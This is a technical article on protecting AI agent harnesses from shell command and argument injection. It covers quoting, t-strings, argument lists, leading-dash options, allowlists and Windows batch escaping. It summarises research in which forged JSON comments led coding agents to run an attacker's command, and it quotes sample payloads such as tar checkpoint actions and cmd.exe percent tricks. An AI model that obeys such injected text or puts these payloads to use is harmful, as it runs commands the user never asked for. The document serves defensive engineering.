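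A value's position in the command also matters. `while` contains only safe characters, so `shlex.quote` returns it without quotes. It is an ordinary word when used as an argument, but it starts a loop when used as the command name. In *shlex.quote and pipes.quote do not quote shell keywords*, Drake (2016) replied to a report about this that an application should not use a shell if it doesn't want the shell itself to handle a command. The development version of Python's *shlex* has a new option, `force`, that adds quotes to every value. Since a shell recognises keywords only when they are unquoted, this would make it treat `while` as an ordinary name, but it would not help with case C.

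### Commands that the model writes whole

A quoting function must be given the value to quote, such as a file name. When the model writes the whole command, the command does not mark where that value begins and ends.

If the harness quotes the whole string, the shell looks for one program called `gzip minutes; touch EXTRA.pdf` and does not find it. Every other command with an argument fails in the same way. A milder version would leave the spaces alone and escape only the other metacharacters. That stops case A, but it also disables the features for which agents use a shell. Suppose the model wants to count the lines that mention a budget:

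```
grep budget agenda.txt | wc -l
```

A backslash before the vertical bar stops the shell from treating it as a pipe. The text-search program grep then receives the bar and `wc` as the names of two more files to search, and `-l` as one of its own options. Similarly, the shell reads `\$HOME` as the five literal characters `$HOME` instead of replacing it with the path of the user's home folder.

Even a more sophisticated sanitiser cannot determine from the command string alone whether it needs quotes. An agent might produce `gzip minutes; touch EXTRA.pdf` while trying to compress a file with the hostile name `minutes; touch EXTRA.pdf`, in which case the name needs quotes. It might equally produce the same string, with no quotes needed, because a user asked it to compress `minutes` and then create an empty `EXTRA.pdf`.

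The model can quote the name itself, since it has the context to identify what the command is meant to do. But the defence then depends on the model quoting every name correctly, including names an attacker designed to be difficult to quote. The harness can't add a second layer of quoting as a precaution, because quoting a value twice changes it.

A harness could also keep file names out of the command the model writes. MITRE suggests that when a program can list all acceptable file names, it should give each a fixed identifier, such as a number, and refuse anything else. The harness could number the files in a folder, have the model write `gzip {3}`, and then replace `{3}` with the quoted name. This restores the boundary between the command and the file name, although the model might still put the placeholder inside quotes by writing `gzip "{3}"`.

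Shell variables avoid most of that problem. The harness stores the name in a variable, and the model writes `gzip "$file3"`. As Wooledge explains, the shell does no further processing on a value it inserts between double quotes. If the model forgets the quotes, the shell may split the name or expand a wildcard in it, but it still runs only gzip. The protection ends if the value reaches a second shell. In `ssh home "gzip $file3"`, the local shell inserts the name and the remote shell parses it as part of a command.

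Agents can get the same benefit without any change to the harness by writing a loop over the files:

```
for f in *; do gzip "$f"; done
```

Here the names never pass through the model's text, so cases A and B work. Case C still goes wrong, and the loop doesn't fix case D.

### Templates that keep the boundary

Developers who write the command themselves can use a language feature that keeps fixed text and values separate until a library has quoted the values. JavaScript's tagged templates are one example. In `` sh`gzip ${name}` ``, JavaScript passes the fixed text and the value of `name` to the function `sh` separately, so `sh` can quote the value before joining the two.

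Python gained something similar in version 3.14, released on 7 October 2025. Its older f-strings, such as `f"gzip {name}"`, immediately join text and values into an ordinary string. The new template strings, or t-strings, look almost the same, but `t"gzip {name}"` produces an object that keeps the value separate from the text. A 2015 Python proposal had already suggested the idea, and preventing injection into shell commands was one of its main reasons.

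A t-string does not quote anything by itself, so a function has to do the quoting. Humrich and Coghlan proposed in April 2025 that `subprocess`, Python's standard module for starting other programs, should accept t-strings directly. If the developer asked for a shell, Python would apply `shlex.quote` to each inserted value. Otherwise, Python would turn the template into an argument list and start the program without a shell. In both cases the developer would write a single readable line.

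The proposal's sample code contains a quoting mistake. It quotes each value and then passes all the pieces to `shlex.join`, which quotes the values a second time and also quotes the fixed text. For `t"cat {myfile}"`, the shell would look for a program whose name is `cat` followed by a space. The rest of the proposal makes the intention clear and the fix is trivial, but a mistake like this in a document about safe quoting suggests that quoting is easy to get wrong.

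In the forum discussion of *PEP 787*, the main objection was that `subprocess.run()` also accepts ordinary strings. A developer who types `f` instead of `t` gets an unprotected command that still works in every normal test. One participant called the function "a notorious security bug magnet" and opposed letting it take both types. Several participants preferred a separate command object that would accept only templates. Another participant thought ordinary strings were the real problem and suggested that Python discourage them, or at least warn about them.

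The proposal's status is "Deferred". Humrich and Coghlan concluded from the discussion that t-strings might offer the convenience of shell syntax without a system shell. They planned an experimental library, followed by a revised draft for Python 3.15, but Python 3.15 came out on 9 October 2026 without the feature. Python lists only one existing module as supporting t-strings, `pprint`, which formats data for display.

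Independent libraries have filled part of the gap. PyPI's *shellsafe* (version 0.3.5, September 2026) has one function that never starts a shell and another that quotes values for commands with pipes. It does not allow an inserted value to be the program's name, or shell features to be used on Windows. PyPI's *tshu* accepts only t-strings, so it rejects a string mistyped with an `f` prefix, and it passes the values to bash in variables with random names. Developers still have to put double quotes around a placeholder to keep a name with spaces as a single argument. Its authors describe it as work in progress.

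For agents, templates are a good remedy for pasting outside content into commands. A template would have automatically quoted the Codex branch name or the parameters in git-mcp-server. Templates do not fix a command that the model supplies as a finished string. They can help when the model writes a Python script, if the script reads the file names from the folder and the model does not type them into the fixed part of a template.

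### Removing characters from text that the model reads

Sanitising can also happen earlier, before outside content reaches the model. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of this in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. Their sanitiser stripped characters from text a model was about to read, rather than from shell command arguments.

The attack that Choi and colleagues studied can nevertheless end in a shell command. A user asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in an online discussion. The agent fetches the comments in JSON, a format that marks the parts of a record with quotation marks and braces. An attacker's comment contains text that looks like the end of one comment and the start of another by the maintainer. The agent treats the forged comment as real and runs the command in it. Choi and colleagues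 got this to work on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

Escaping does not reliably stop a language model from treating an attacker's text as a real boundary. In the standard version of the attack on JSON, the attacker's quotation marks have backslashes in front of them, so an ordinary parser treats them as plain text, but the models often mistook them for boundaries. With GPT-5.2, the attack succeeded 41.8% of the time with escaped quotation marks and 38.8% with dollar signs in their place. A quoting function can guarantee how a shell reads text because the shell follows exact rules. Language models have no such rules, so the sanitiser has to delete anything that might look like a boundary.

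Choi and colleagues tested this on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with questions such as who wrote the first comment in a list. An attack counted as successful if the model answered with the attacker's data. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest model:

| | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Correct answers without an attack, before | Correct answers without an attack, after |
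|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON records | 31.3–43.3% | 0–3.0% | 81.2–84.8% | 67.9–72.3% |
| Web page elements | 33.3–100% | 0–26.7% | 97.8–100% | 67.2–80.6% |

Individual models lost between 10 and 17 percentage points of accuracy on JSON and between 17 and 31 on web pages, because the sanitiser removed characters that appear in web addresses and file paths as well as in attacks. Deletion is a bad choice for file names for the same reason. Choi and colleagues call the defence impractical. The figures are for single questions about a piece of data. An agent that has to answer many such questions correctly in one task could lose more, but Choi and colleagues did not test the sanitiser on complete tasks.

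Marking the genuine boundaries reduced accuracy on harmless questions much less than deleting the false ones. Choi and colleagues added six random characters to the name of each JSON field and told the model to trust only fields that carried them, much as SQLCHECK wraps inputs in random markers. Attack success fell to between 0 and 3.0%, and the models still answered 74.1 to 83.9% of the harmless questions correctly. In a test of complete agent tasks with GPT-5.2, however, the random markers only reduced attack success from 49.1% to 28.7%. Many of the remaining attacks added a false entry to a list, such as an extra payment, and the agent included it in the total even though its marker was wrong.

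## Passing arguments without a shell

Quoting prepares a value for a shell to read. A harness can instead give the operating system a finished argument list without using a shell. This goes straight to step 7 of the shell's work, so no shell parses the value.

On Linux and macOS, one program starts another by making a request called `execve` to the operating system. The caller supplies the program's location, a list of strings and the environment variables. The operating system copies the strings into the new program's memory without giving special meaning to any spaces, quotation marks or semicolons in them.

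A command that goes through a shell also begins with `execve`, but the program it starts is the shell. *Avoiding Command Injection in Node.js* shows this with a trace of `exec`, a function in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. `exec` starts `/bin/sh` with three strings, the last of which is the entire command. In case A, the lists with and without a shell are:

```
["/bin/sh", "-c", "gzip minutes; touch EXTRA.pdf"]
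["gzip", "minutes; touch EXTRA.pdf"]
```

The shell treats its last string as a command and parses it from step 1. gzip treats its last string as a file name.

### The two kinds of call

In code, the difference is easy to overlook:

| | Through a shell | Without a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Python | `subprocess.run("gzip " + name, shell=True)` | `subprocess.run(["gzip", name])` |
| Node.js | `exec("gzip " + name)` | `execFile("gzip", [name])` |

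Python recommends `run` wherever it is sufficient, and leaves the shell off by default.

With the list form, case A is harmless. gzip receives `minutes; touch EXTRA.pdf` as one argument, compresses that file, and `touch` never runs. Case B works too, because gzip treats the apostrophe and the space in `Anna's notes.pdf` as ordinary characters. Case C fails just as it did with a shell, because gzip still reads `-d` as an option. The list form makes no difference to case D, where the command the model generates is `["touch", "EXTRA.pdf"]`.

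OpenStack's *Use subprocess securely*, from an open-source cloud computing project, recommends the same switch from a string to a list.

### Calls that bring the shell back

A developer can pass arguments as a list and still invoke a shell. BoostSecurity's *code unsafe child process* includes `spawn('ls', [userInput], {shell: true})` among its insecure Node.js examples. Node.js joins the command and its arguments into one string for the shell, so if `userInput` is `; printenv`, the shell runs `printenv`.

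The same mistake in Python has a different result. As Sun (2017) explains in *Explain why it is recommended to pass args as a string*, Python on Unix uses only the first list element as the command and passes the rest to the shell as the shell's own arguments. `subprocess.run(["gzip", name], shell=True)` therefore runs gzip without a file name, which avoids injection but leaves the file uncompressed.

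On Windows, a program receives its arguments as a single string and splits them itself. Python joins the argument list into that string using the rules of Microsoft's C++ tools, which suit most programs but not `cmd.exe`. This affects batch files (scripts ending in `.bat` or `.cmd`). The bug report *subprocess.Popen on a Windows batch file always acts as if shell=True* explains that Windows runs them by starting `cmd.exe`. The Python 3.9 documentation, quoted by aldwinaldwin (2019), said that `subprocess` would "never implicitly call a system shell". That was wrong for batch files, and the bug report concludes that Python can do little except document the risk. Node.js' *child process* documentation says that `execFile` cannot launch batch files on its own. Coding agents run into this regularly, since npm, the usual package manager for JavaScript, is a `.cmd` file on Windows.

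Java's `Runtime.exec` avoids the shell but still takes the command as one string. *OS Command Injection Defense Cheat Sheet* tested it with four shell operators, each followed by a second command, and the second command never ran. But `Runtime.exec` splits the string at spaces, so the file name `Anna's notes.pdf` would become two arguments, `Anna's` and `notes.pdf`. An attacker could also add an option to the command by putting a space and `-d` in a file name. The cheat sheet recommends `ProcessBuilder`, which takes the arguments separately.

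### Argument injection

Quoting cannot fix argument injection (CWE-88), the problem in case C. `shlex.quote("-d")` returns `-d` unchanged, since both characters are in its safe set, and the shell would remove any quotation marks before passing the argument to the program. Putting the file name last doesn't help either, because GNU programs generally accept options after file names, so `gzip agenda.txt -d` also decompresses.

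The damage depends on what options the program has. gzip's are fairly mild, but GNU tar, which packs files into an archive, has an option that runs a command at regular intervals while it works. Suppose a harness lists a folder and passes every name to tar:

```
["tar", "-czf", "backup.tar.gz", "--checkpoint=1",
 "--checkpoint-action=exec=touch EXTRA.pdf", "agenda.txt"]
```

The two long strings in the middle are file names that an attacker chose. `tar` reads them as options and starts a shell to run `touch`, even though the harness never used a shell.

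Argument injection can also give an outsider control of a server. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26339* (2026) describes such a flaw in the document-processing part of Hyland's Alfresco Transformation Service. Attackers could exploit the flaw to run code remotely without logging in.

### Remedies for a leading dash

By convention, the argument `--` marks the end of a program's options, and whatever follows is an ordinary argument. A harness can also put `./` in front of a file name. This refers to the same file, since `./` means the current folder, but the argument no longer begins with a dash. A file called `-` shows the difference between the two, because gzip uses a lone dash to mean standard input:

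| File name | `["gzip", name]` | `["gzip", "--", name]` | `["gzip", "./" + name]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `minutes; touch EXTRA.pdf` | Compresses it | Compresses it | Compresses it |
| `Anna's notes.pdf` | Compresses it | Compresses it | Compresses it |
| `-d` | Decompresses standard input | Compresses it | Compresses it |
| `-` | Compresses standard input | Compresses standard input | Compresses it |

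Both remedies also work in shell commands that a model writes. `gzip -- *` and `gzip ./*` each fix case C, but only if the model includes the `--` or `./`.

Some programs do not treat `--` as the end of their options. `echo` just prints it. `find`, which searches folders, is more dangerous. If an agent looks for text files in a folder called `-delete`, it might run

```
["find", "-delete", "-name", "*.txt"]
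```

GNU `find` reads `-delete` in this list as an action rather than a folder name, so it searches the current folder and deletes everything it can there, because `-delete` runs before the name check. Adding `--` before the folder name doesn't help, because `find` still treats any later argument with a leading dash as part of the search expression. Writing the folder name as `./-delete` works.

Git gives `--` another meaning, using it to mark what follows as file paths. For example, `git checkout -- fix` restores the file `fix` instead of switching to the branch `fix`. Git has a separate marker, `--end-of-options`, for commands where this meaning would conflict with marking the end of options.

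The `./` prefix works with more programs, but only for relative file paths. It would turn a branch name, a server name or a search term into a different value. If the value belongs to an option, the caller can often join the two with an equals sign, as in `--output=-d`, so the program cannot mistake the value for a new option.

Another approach is to strip leading dashes, as the JavaScript quoting library Shescape does by default with its flag protection feature. This stops the injection in case C, but gzip then looks for a file called `d`, so stripping dashes has the same drawback as deleting semicolons. Wiz's *GHSA-gm3r-q2wp-hw87* also reports that the feature's running time grew with the square of the input's length for specially built values, so a long one could stall a service.

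*CWE-77*, a guide to command injection, notes that the list form still needs validation against argument injection. But its suggested rule for file names allows letters, digits, underscores, dots and hyphens in any position. The rule therefore accepts `-d`, which a program could read as an option, and rejects `Anna's notes.pdf`, which is an ordinary file name.

### Keeping the value out of the argument list

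A program cannot mistake a value for an option if the value never enters its argument list. Many programs accept data on standard input, so the harness can open the file itself:

```python
with open(name, "rb") as source, open(name + ".gz", "wb") as target:
    subprocess.run(["gzip"], stdin=source, stdout=target, check=True)
```

gzip never learns the file's name, so `-d` is harmless. In return, the harness has to delete the original afterwards, and the compressed file no longer records what the original was called.

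Environment variables are useful when an argument contains code. awk, a text-processing program, takes a small program as its first argument. If a harness pastes a search term into that program, the term can contain awk code, including a call that runs a shell command. Neither `--` nor `./` prevents this. The harness can instead store the term in an environment variable and keep the awk program fixed:

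```python
subprocess.run(["awk", 'index($0, ENVIRON["TERM_TO_FIND"])', "agenda.txt"],
               env={**os.environ, "TERM_TO_FIND": term})
```

awk prints each line that contains the term and never interprets the term as code. This works because awk reads the variable itself. In `gzip "$name"`, the shell reads the variable and puts its value in gzip's argument list, so `-d` becomes an option again.

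A value can also be a valid argument and still name the wrong file. BoostSecurity gives the example `../../../../etc/passwd`, which has no metacharacters or leading dash but points outside the intended folder. A harness has to check separately that a path points to a permitted file.

### A session ID that became an option

In 2026, Anthropic fixed an argument injection vulnerability in the Claude Agent SDK for Python, its kit for building agents. The SDK includes a copy of the Claude Code command-line program and runs it by default (Anthropic, *claude-agent-sdk 0.2.188*, 2026). A developer can continue an earlier conversation by passing its session ID in the `resume` setting.

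The SDK passed this ID to the command-line program without checking it, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten*. If the ID began with a dash, the program read it as an option. An attacker could supply `--mcp-config`, which defines MCP tool servers. Some of these servers are local programs that Claude Code starts, so their definitions include a command to run. The attacker's command ran as soon as Claude Code started, outside the SDK's permission controls. The ID was a single argument, so the option and its configuration had to fit into one string, which the form `--mcp-config=...` allows.

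The flaw, CVE-2026-96620, is rated "Critical", but it affected only applications that accepted session IDs from an untrusted source. Security NEXT's *「Claude Agent SDK」に引数注入の脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the same condition. Cornelißen's examples of such sources are a URL parameter and a form field. Applications that created and stored the IDs themselves were safe.

An application might plausibly meet the condition. Anthropic tells developers to use `resume` when an application has several sessions, such as one per user, and a web developer might well put the session ID in the page's address. Developers who use the SDK's `ClaudeSDKClient` for a continuous conversation do not need to pass IDs, because the client tracks them.

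Anthropic released the fix in version 0.2.121 on 17 July 2026, and the security advisory followed on 16 October. Another 47 releases had come out by then, so anyone who updated regularly already had the fix.

The `--` marker would have been the wrong fix, because a session ID is the value of an option. Checking the ID's format would have worked, but the check could not simply reject dashes, because Anthropic's example of a genuine ID, `5b3f2c1a-8d4e-4f6b-9a7c-2e1d0f9b8a6c`, contains four. A valid format does not show whose session it is, so an application should also check that the user owns it.

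### Argument lists written by a model

A harness that avoids the shell has to get an argument list from the model. Splitting the model's usual command string does not work well. Python's `shlex.split` turns `gzip minutes; touch EXTRA.pdf` into `gzip`, `minutes;`, `touch` and `EXTRA.pdf`. This prevents the injection, but gzip then looks for three files that the user never mentioned. Given `gzip Anna's notes.pdf`, `shlex.split` reports an unclosed quotation and returns nothing.

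The harness can instead ask the model to write the argument list in JSON. The model still decides where each file name begins and ends, but JSON's rules are much simpler than a shell's. Inside a JSON string, the model must escape double quotation marks and backslashes, but not apostrophes, semicolons or dollar signs. If it makes a mistake, the harness will often receive invalid JSON and can ask again.

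Passing arguments without a shell protects against mistakes in copying a name, but it does not restrict a model that can choose the program, since `["bash", "-c", "..."]` is also a valid argument list.

### What an agent loses without a shell

Without a shell, `["gzip", "*.txt"]` makes gzip look for a file literally named `*.txt`. `$HOME` is not expanded, and a vertical bar or an angle bracket becomes an ordinary argument. The agent also loses the shell's loops and its ability to run a command only if the previous one succeeded.

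A developer can rebuild most of this in code. The pipeline from earlier, `grep budget agenda.txt | wc -l`, becomes:

```python
found = subprocess.run(["grep", "--", "budget", "agenda.txt"],
                       capture_output=True)
subprocess.run(["wc", "-l"], input=found.stdout)
```

But agents get many requests that no developer wrote code for in advance. If a user asks for the ten largest PDFs in a folder and its subfolders, a model with a shell can write one line:

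```
find . -name '*.pdf' -exec du -k {} + | sort -rn | head
```

To list the ten largest files, a shell pipeline can use `find` to gather the files, `du` to measure them, `sort` to put the largest first and `head` to keep ten. If the harness can run only one program at a time, the model has to read the full list of sizes and either sort it itself or pass it to another program. With thousands of files this is slow, and the model may make mistakes.

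Removing the shell to prevent case A can also make prompt injection, as in case D, more likely. A pipe sends text from one program to the next without passing it to the model. In the `grep` pipeline the model receives only a number, but if an agent runs the two programs separately, the model may receive every matching line, including any instructions an attacker put there. The harness can avoid this by connecting the programs itself.

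### Dedicated file tools

The usual substitute for simple shell commands is a set of tools that each do one job. Claude Code has Read, Write and Edit for files, Grep for searching their contents and Glob for finding them by name. The model fills in parameters such as a path, and the harness performs the operation in its own code.

This is also the best fix for case C. *CWE-77* recommends archive libraries in place of the programs tar, zip and gzip. With Python's own gzip library, a compression tool could be as short as this:

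```python
with open(name, "rb") as source, gzip.open(name + ".gz", "wb") as target:
    shutil.copyfileobj(source, target)
os.remove(name)
```

There is no command line, so `-d` is just a file name, and so are the names in cases A and B. A tool for moving files can call a library function in the same way.

Passing arguments without a shell gives weaker protection if a tool runs another program internally. A search tool might run ripgrep, a search program whose `--pre` option runs a chosen program on each file. If the tool puts the search term directly into ripgrep's argument list, ripgrep can treat a term that begins with a dash as an option. Putting `-e` before the term prevents this, because ripgrep always treats the argument after `-e` as the pattern.

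File tools also need reliable checks on which files they may touch. Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code 2.1.251 lists two fixes involving symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file or folder elsewhere. Before the fixes, Read, Write and Edit checked a path and then opened it, so anyone who swapped in a link between the two steps could send the tool outside the approved location. Grep and Glob failed to apply some bans on reading files when the search went through a link. Neither problem is an injection, and quoting or argument lists would not have prevented either one.

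Adding dedicated tools does not remove the shell. The Claude Agent SDK gives the model a shell tool, Bash, by default. Bash stays available even if a developer lists only Read and Edit in `allowed_tools`, because that setting only determines which tools run without a permission prompt. To block Bash, the developer has to name it in `disallowed_tools`.

Even then, an agent that can edit files may be able to run commands indirectly. If it changes a project's build script and someone later builds the project, the new commands run.

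### Tasks that still need a shell

Running a program does not require a shell. A harness can start a compiler or a test suite with an argument list, which, together with the file tools, is enough for many coding tasks.

A lot of software depends on shell scripts, which need a shell to run. `["npm", "test"]` contains no shell syntax, but npm takes the project's test command from a settings file and runs it through a shell. So even though the harness doesn't pass the model's text through a shell, a shell still parses text from the repository, which a stranger may have written. Installation instructions often consist of shell commands too, and some of these change the shell session's settings, so later commands have to run in the same session.

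A shell is also hard to replace for unplanned work on large amounts of data, such as filtering a log file too big for the model's context. The model could write a short Python script instead, and Python's file functions would handle the names in cases A, B and C correctly. But the harness would then be running arbitrary Python code instead of arbitrary shell commands, and an instruction hidden in `agenda.txt` could influence either.

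## Rejecting values that break a fixed rule

A harness can use almost any file name if it quotes the name or passes it in an argument list, but it can also reject unusual names. The developer defines a rule for permitted values, and the harness checks each value against that rule before it builds a command. If a value does not match, the harness stops with an error and runs nothing.

For file names, the rule could look like this in Python:

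```python
NAME = re.compile(r"[A-Za-z0-9_][A-Za-z0-9._-]{0,99}")

def checked(name):
    if NAME.fullmatch(name) is None:
        raise ValueError("file name not allowed")
    return name
```

A name must start with an unaccented letter, a digit or an underscore. Up to 99 more characters may follow, and these can also be dots and hyphens. Since a name cannot start with a hyphen, no program will read it as an option. The pattern does not allow slashes or match `..`, so a name cannot be a path to another folder.

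The pattern rejects case A because of its semicolon and case C because of its first character. It also rejects case B because of the apostrophe in `Anna's notes.pdf`, although that file is harmless. Case D passes because the rule does not cover the file's contents.

### Allowed characters and forbidden characters

This pattern is an allowlist. A denylist instead names the forbidden characters and lets everything else through. MITRE warns that denylists often cover only the best-known bad inputs, and NCC Group's *The disadvantages of a blacklist based approach to input validation* (2018) calls compiling an effective list the main obstacle.

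A denylist copied from the *OS Command Injection Defense Cheat Sheet* can easily leave a gap. The cheat sheet lists nine characters that a pattern should not allow, `` & | ; $ > < ` \ ! ``, and excludes white space in a separate remark. A developer who copied only the nine would cover eight of the fifteen characters that The Open Group says a writer must quote. The seven missing characters include the newline, which ends a command just as a semicolon does. A file name consisting of `minutes`, a newline and `touch EXTRA.pdf` would pass the denylist, and a command that included the name unquoted would run `touch`.

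A denylist can also become incomplete when the software moves to another operating system. The percent sign is harmless in bash but not in `cmd.exe`, so a denylist written for Linux lacks a character that it needs on Windows. An allowlist that omits the percent sign rejects it on both.

Denylists refuse fewer harmless names. A Russian or Chinese file name contains no characters special to a shell, so it passes a denylist but not the pattern above. MITRE also considers denylists useful for detecting attacks and rejecting badly malformed input.

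### Checking the exact bytes

A check is useful only if the harness then uses the same bytes that it checked. In one of MITRE's examples, a web page that looks up domain names receives `cwe.mitre.org%20%3B%20/bin/ls%20-l`. A search for semicolons finds none, but the program then decodes `%3B` into a semicolon and the shell runs `ls`. The harness has to check the value after decoding it and after any other step that changes the text, such as trimming spaces or converting between forms of Unicode.

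A pattern can also match less of the value than its author thinks. The cheat sheet's sample pattern is `^[a-z0-9]{3,10}$`. The dollar sign stands for the end of the text, but in Python it also matches just before a final newline, so `re.match` accepts `agenda` with a newline after it. If a harness pastes that value into the middle of a command, the shell treats the rest of the line as a new command. `fullmatch`, used above, accepts a value only if the pattern matches the whole string.

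If an agent's harness checks the names in a folder listing and the model then retypes one of them in a command, the harness runs a string it hasn't checked. The check therefore belongs in the code that starts the program.

### The cost in ordinary file names

The table lists ten typical file names. The second column shows the results of applying the pattern above. The third shows the results when the pattern also allows spaces and the letters and digits of every script. The rule in the last column rejects only names that begin with a dash or contain a control character, such as a newline.

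| File name | Strict pattern | With spaces and all scripts | No leading dash or control character |
|---|---|---|---|
| `agenda.txt` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `budget_2026.xlsx` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `IMG-0412.jpg` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `Meeting notes.docx` | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| `Anna's notes.pdf` | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| `report (1).pdf` | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
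| `invoice [final].pdf` | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| `Müller.pdf` | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| `отчёт.docx` | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| `会议记录.pdf` | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| **Refused** | **7** | **3** | **0** |

The strict pattern rejects seven out of ten harmless names. The list is invented and has more awkward names than usual, so the rejection rate in a real folder could be much lower. It could also be higher, since the pattern would reject nearly all file names written in Russian or Chinese.

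Even a low rejection rate can make a task likely to fail if it covers many files. Suppose each file name has a one-in-twenty chance of breaking the rule, independently of the others, and the harness abandons the whole task if it rejects any name. A folder of twenty files then passes the check with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

A wider pattern can still reject valid names. Python's `\w` matches letters, digits and underscores in any script, but not the combining marks used to write many Hindi vowels, so a rule built on it rejects ordinary Hindi names. Radical Notion's *CWE-35* instead suggests narrowing the pattern to allow only one dot per name where feasible, as a precaution against `..` in paths, but this would reject `backup.tar.gz`.

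How strict the rule needs to be depends on how the harness puts the value into the command. If the harness pastes names in without quotes, only the strict pattern is safe. If the harness uses an argument list, the loosest of the three is enough for gzip. It accepts cases A and B, which gzip compresses correctly, and rejects case C.

### Values with a narrow form

Rejecting a value does far less harm when valid values have a fixed format, because a value that breaks the format is almost certainly a mistake or an attack.

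| Value | Permitted form | Legitimate values refused |
|---|---|---|
| Commit hash, git's identifier for a saved version | 40 characters from `0–9` and `a–f` (64 in repositories that use git's newer hash) | Shortened hashes |
| Port number | A whole number from 1 to 65535 | None |
| Session ID in the Claude Agent SDK's format | Groups of 8, 4, 4, 4 and 12 such characters, joined by hyphens | None |

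The session ID rule would have stopped the attack on the Claude Agent SDK, since `--mcp-config=...` fails at its first character. For a port number, the harness can go further and convert the text to an integer, check the range, and write the integer into the command. Python's conversion accepts stray spaces and digits from other writing systems, but these don't reach the command because the harness writes the integer instead of the original text.

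When only a few values are valid, the harness can compare the input against a list of them. MITRE describes a web application that passes a backup type to a Windows batch file, where an attacker can append `& del` and a path. A database has only a handful of backup types, so the application could have checked the input against a list. This check also rejects values that are well formed but make no sense, such as MITRE's example of "boat" in a field for colours.

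Git restricts branch names, but its rules allow semicolons and dollar signs, so a harness still needs to quote the names or pass them in an argument list.

### Banning bad names at the source

Wheeler has argued since 2009 that operating systems should refuse to create troublesome filenames, so that individual programs would not need to check for them. The ban would mainly cover control characters (bytes 1 to 31, which include newline, tab and escape), leading dashes, and names that are not valid UTF-8, the usual encoding for text. Wheeler thinks banning spaces is probably hopeless and doubts that many metacharacters could be forbidden on every system. The full ban would therefore remove case C but leave cases A and B as they are.

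Wheeler argues from how people write scripts in practice. Experts have recommended `./*` over `*` for decades, but Wheeler thinks "the teaching is not working". A small limit on filenames would make many existing scripts correct without edits.

Newlines matter to agents in particular, because many programs list files one per line. If one file's name is `agenda.txt` followed by a newline and `budget.xlsx`, it appears in the listing as two files. An agent asked to delete that file may instead delete two other files, the ones actually named `agenda.txt` and `budget.xlsx`.

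In 2010 Wheeler, in *Forbid newline, or even bytes 1 through 31 (inclusive), in filenames*, asked the Austin Group, which maintains POSIX, to make systems refuse new names with control characters and hide existing ones. The discussion ran for thirteen years and soon narrowed to the newline. Several objections came up:

- Hidden files would still exist. Malware could use them, and an administrator might be unable to delete a folder that contained one.
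- Old disks, archives and network drives already hold such names, and an investigator looking into a break-in has to be able to read them.
- File names are sequences of bytes and not characters, so a byte that means "newline" in one encoding might be part of a letter in another. An editor of the standard replied that POSIX already requires the newline to be a single byte with the same value in every encoding a system supports.
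- Linux would probably ignore the rule. Scripts that relied on the ban would then be unsafe on most of the machines that POSIX matters to.

The last objection is the strongest, because a ban that holds only on some systems encourages people to drop precautions they still need. The committee's 2024 standard encourages, but does not require, functions that create files to report an error if a new name contains a newline. It gives similar advice for utilities and warns that a future edition may make that advice a requirement. The standard also adopted options for separating names with the zero byte, such as `find -print0` and `xargs -0`.

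Linux still allows newlines in filenames, although POSIX.1-2024 encourages systems to reject them. Colomar (2025), in *newlines in filenames; POSIX.1-2024*, proposed saying so in the Linux manual pages and asked whether anyone intended to change this. Ts'o (2025), in *Re: newlines in filenames*, scorned the committee's discussion in reply. Another reply in the thread, also titled *Re: newlines in filenames*, found "absolutely no actual upside" in options that limit the characters allowed in filenames.

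An administrator may eventually be able to ban unsafe filenames locally. On a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2025), Wheeler described a draft Linux security module that by default would refuse to create names with control characters, a leading dash, a trailing space or invalid UTF-8. Polatel (2024) reports in *Re: shell wildcard expansion (un)safety* that the sandbox Sydbox already restricts control characters, and that at first the restriction couldn't be turned off. Even without either tool, a harness can refuse or replace bad names when it unpacks an archive or saves an attachment, because it is the program creating the files.

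### Escape where possible, otherwise refuse

Quoting and rejection can be combined, as the programming language Rust did in April 2024 after the security engineer RyotaK found that several languages passed arguments unsafely to Windows batch files.

The trouble comes from the single string in which Windows passes arguments. Under the Microsoft rules that most programs follow, a backslash makes a quotation mark literal, but `cmd.exe`, which runs batch files, does not treat the backslash that way. RyotaK (2024), in *BatBadBut*, demonstrates the result with the argument `"&calc.exe`. The language's library escapes it as

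```
"\"&calc.exe"
```

For `cmd.exe` the second quotation mark closes the quotation, so the ampersand is outside it and starts a new command, the Windows calculator.

Escaping with the caret, which `cmd.exe` does recognise as an escape character, is not enough. `cmd.exe` replaces variables such as `%PATH%` before it does any other parsing, and a caret does not make a percent sign literal inside double quotes. The built-in variable `CMDCMDLINE` holds the command line that started `cmd.exe`, and that line often ends in a quotation mark. An attacker can write `%CMDCMDLINE:~-1%` to extract the last character and produce a quotation mark without typing one.

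The Rust team found no method that escapes every argument correctly, as Albini (2024), in *CVE-2024-24576*, explains. Rust's documentation promised that arguments would reach the program unchanged, so the library could not quietly delete the difficult characters either. It now returns an error, `InvalidInput`, when it cannot escape an argument safely. In Rust's source code, the rule for each argument to a batch file works roughly like this:

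1. If the argument contains a carriage return, a newline or a zero byte, return an error.
2. If it is empty, ends in a backslash, or contains a control character or any ASCII character outside a short safe list, put it in double quotes.
3. Double every quotation mark, along with any backslashes directly before it.
4. Replace every percent sign with `%%cd:~,%`. The part after the first percent sign asks for an empty piece of a built-in variable, so `cmd.exe` turns the whole thing back into a single percent sign.

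Step 2 has an allowlist, but it quotes a value containing other characters rather than rejecting it, so `Anna's notes.pdf` and `50% off.pdf` both get through. `-d` also passes, because the rule covers `cmd.exe` and not the options of the program it runs. RyotaK's recipe for developers has similar steps but deletes newlines, which changes the value, whereas in Rust the caller gets an error.

The drawbacks are small. Tenable's *CVE-2024-24576* notes that the new logic "errs on the conservative side" and could reject valid arguments. For instance, an agent that passes a multi-line commit message to a batch file would get an error. Developers who want to do the escaping themselves can bypass the check. According to Rust's documentation, the set of characters it refuses may change between releases.

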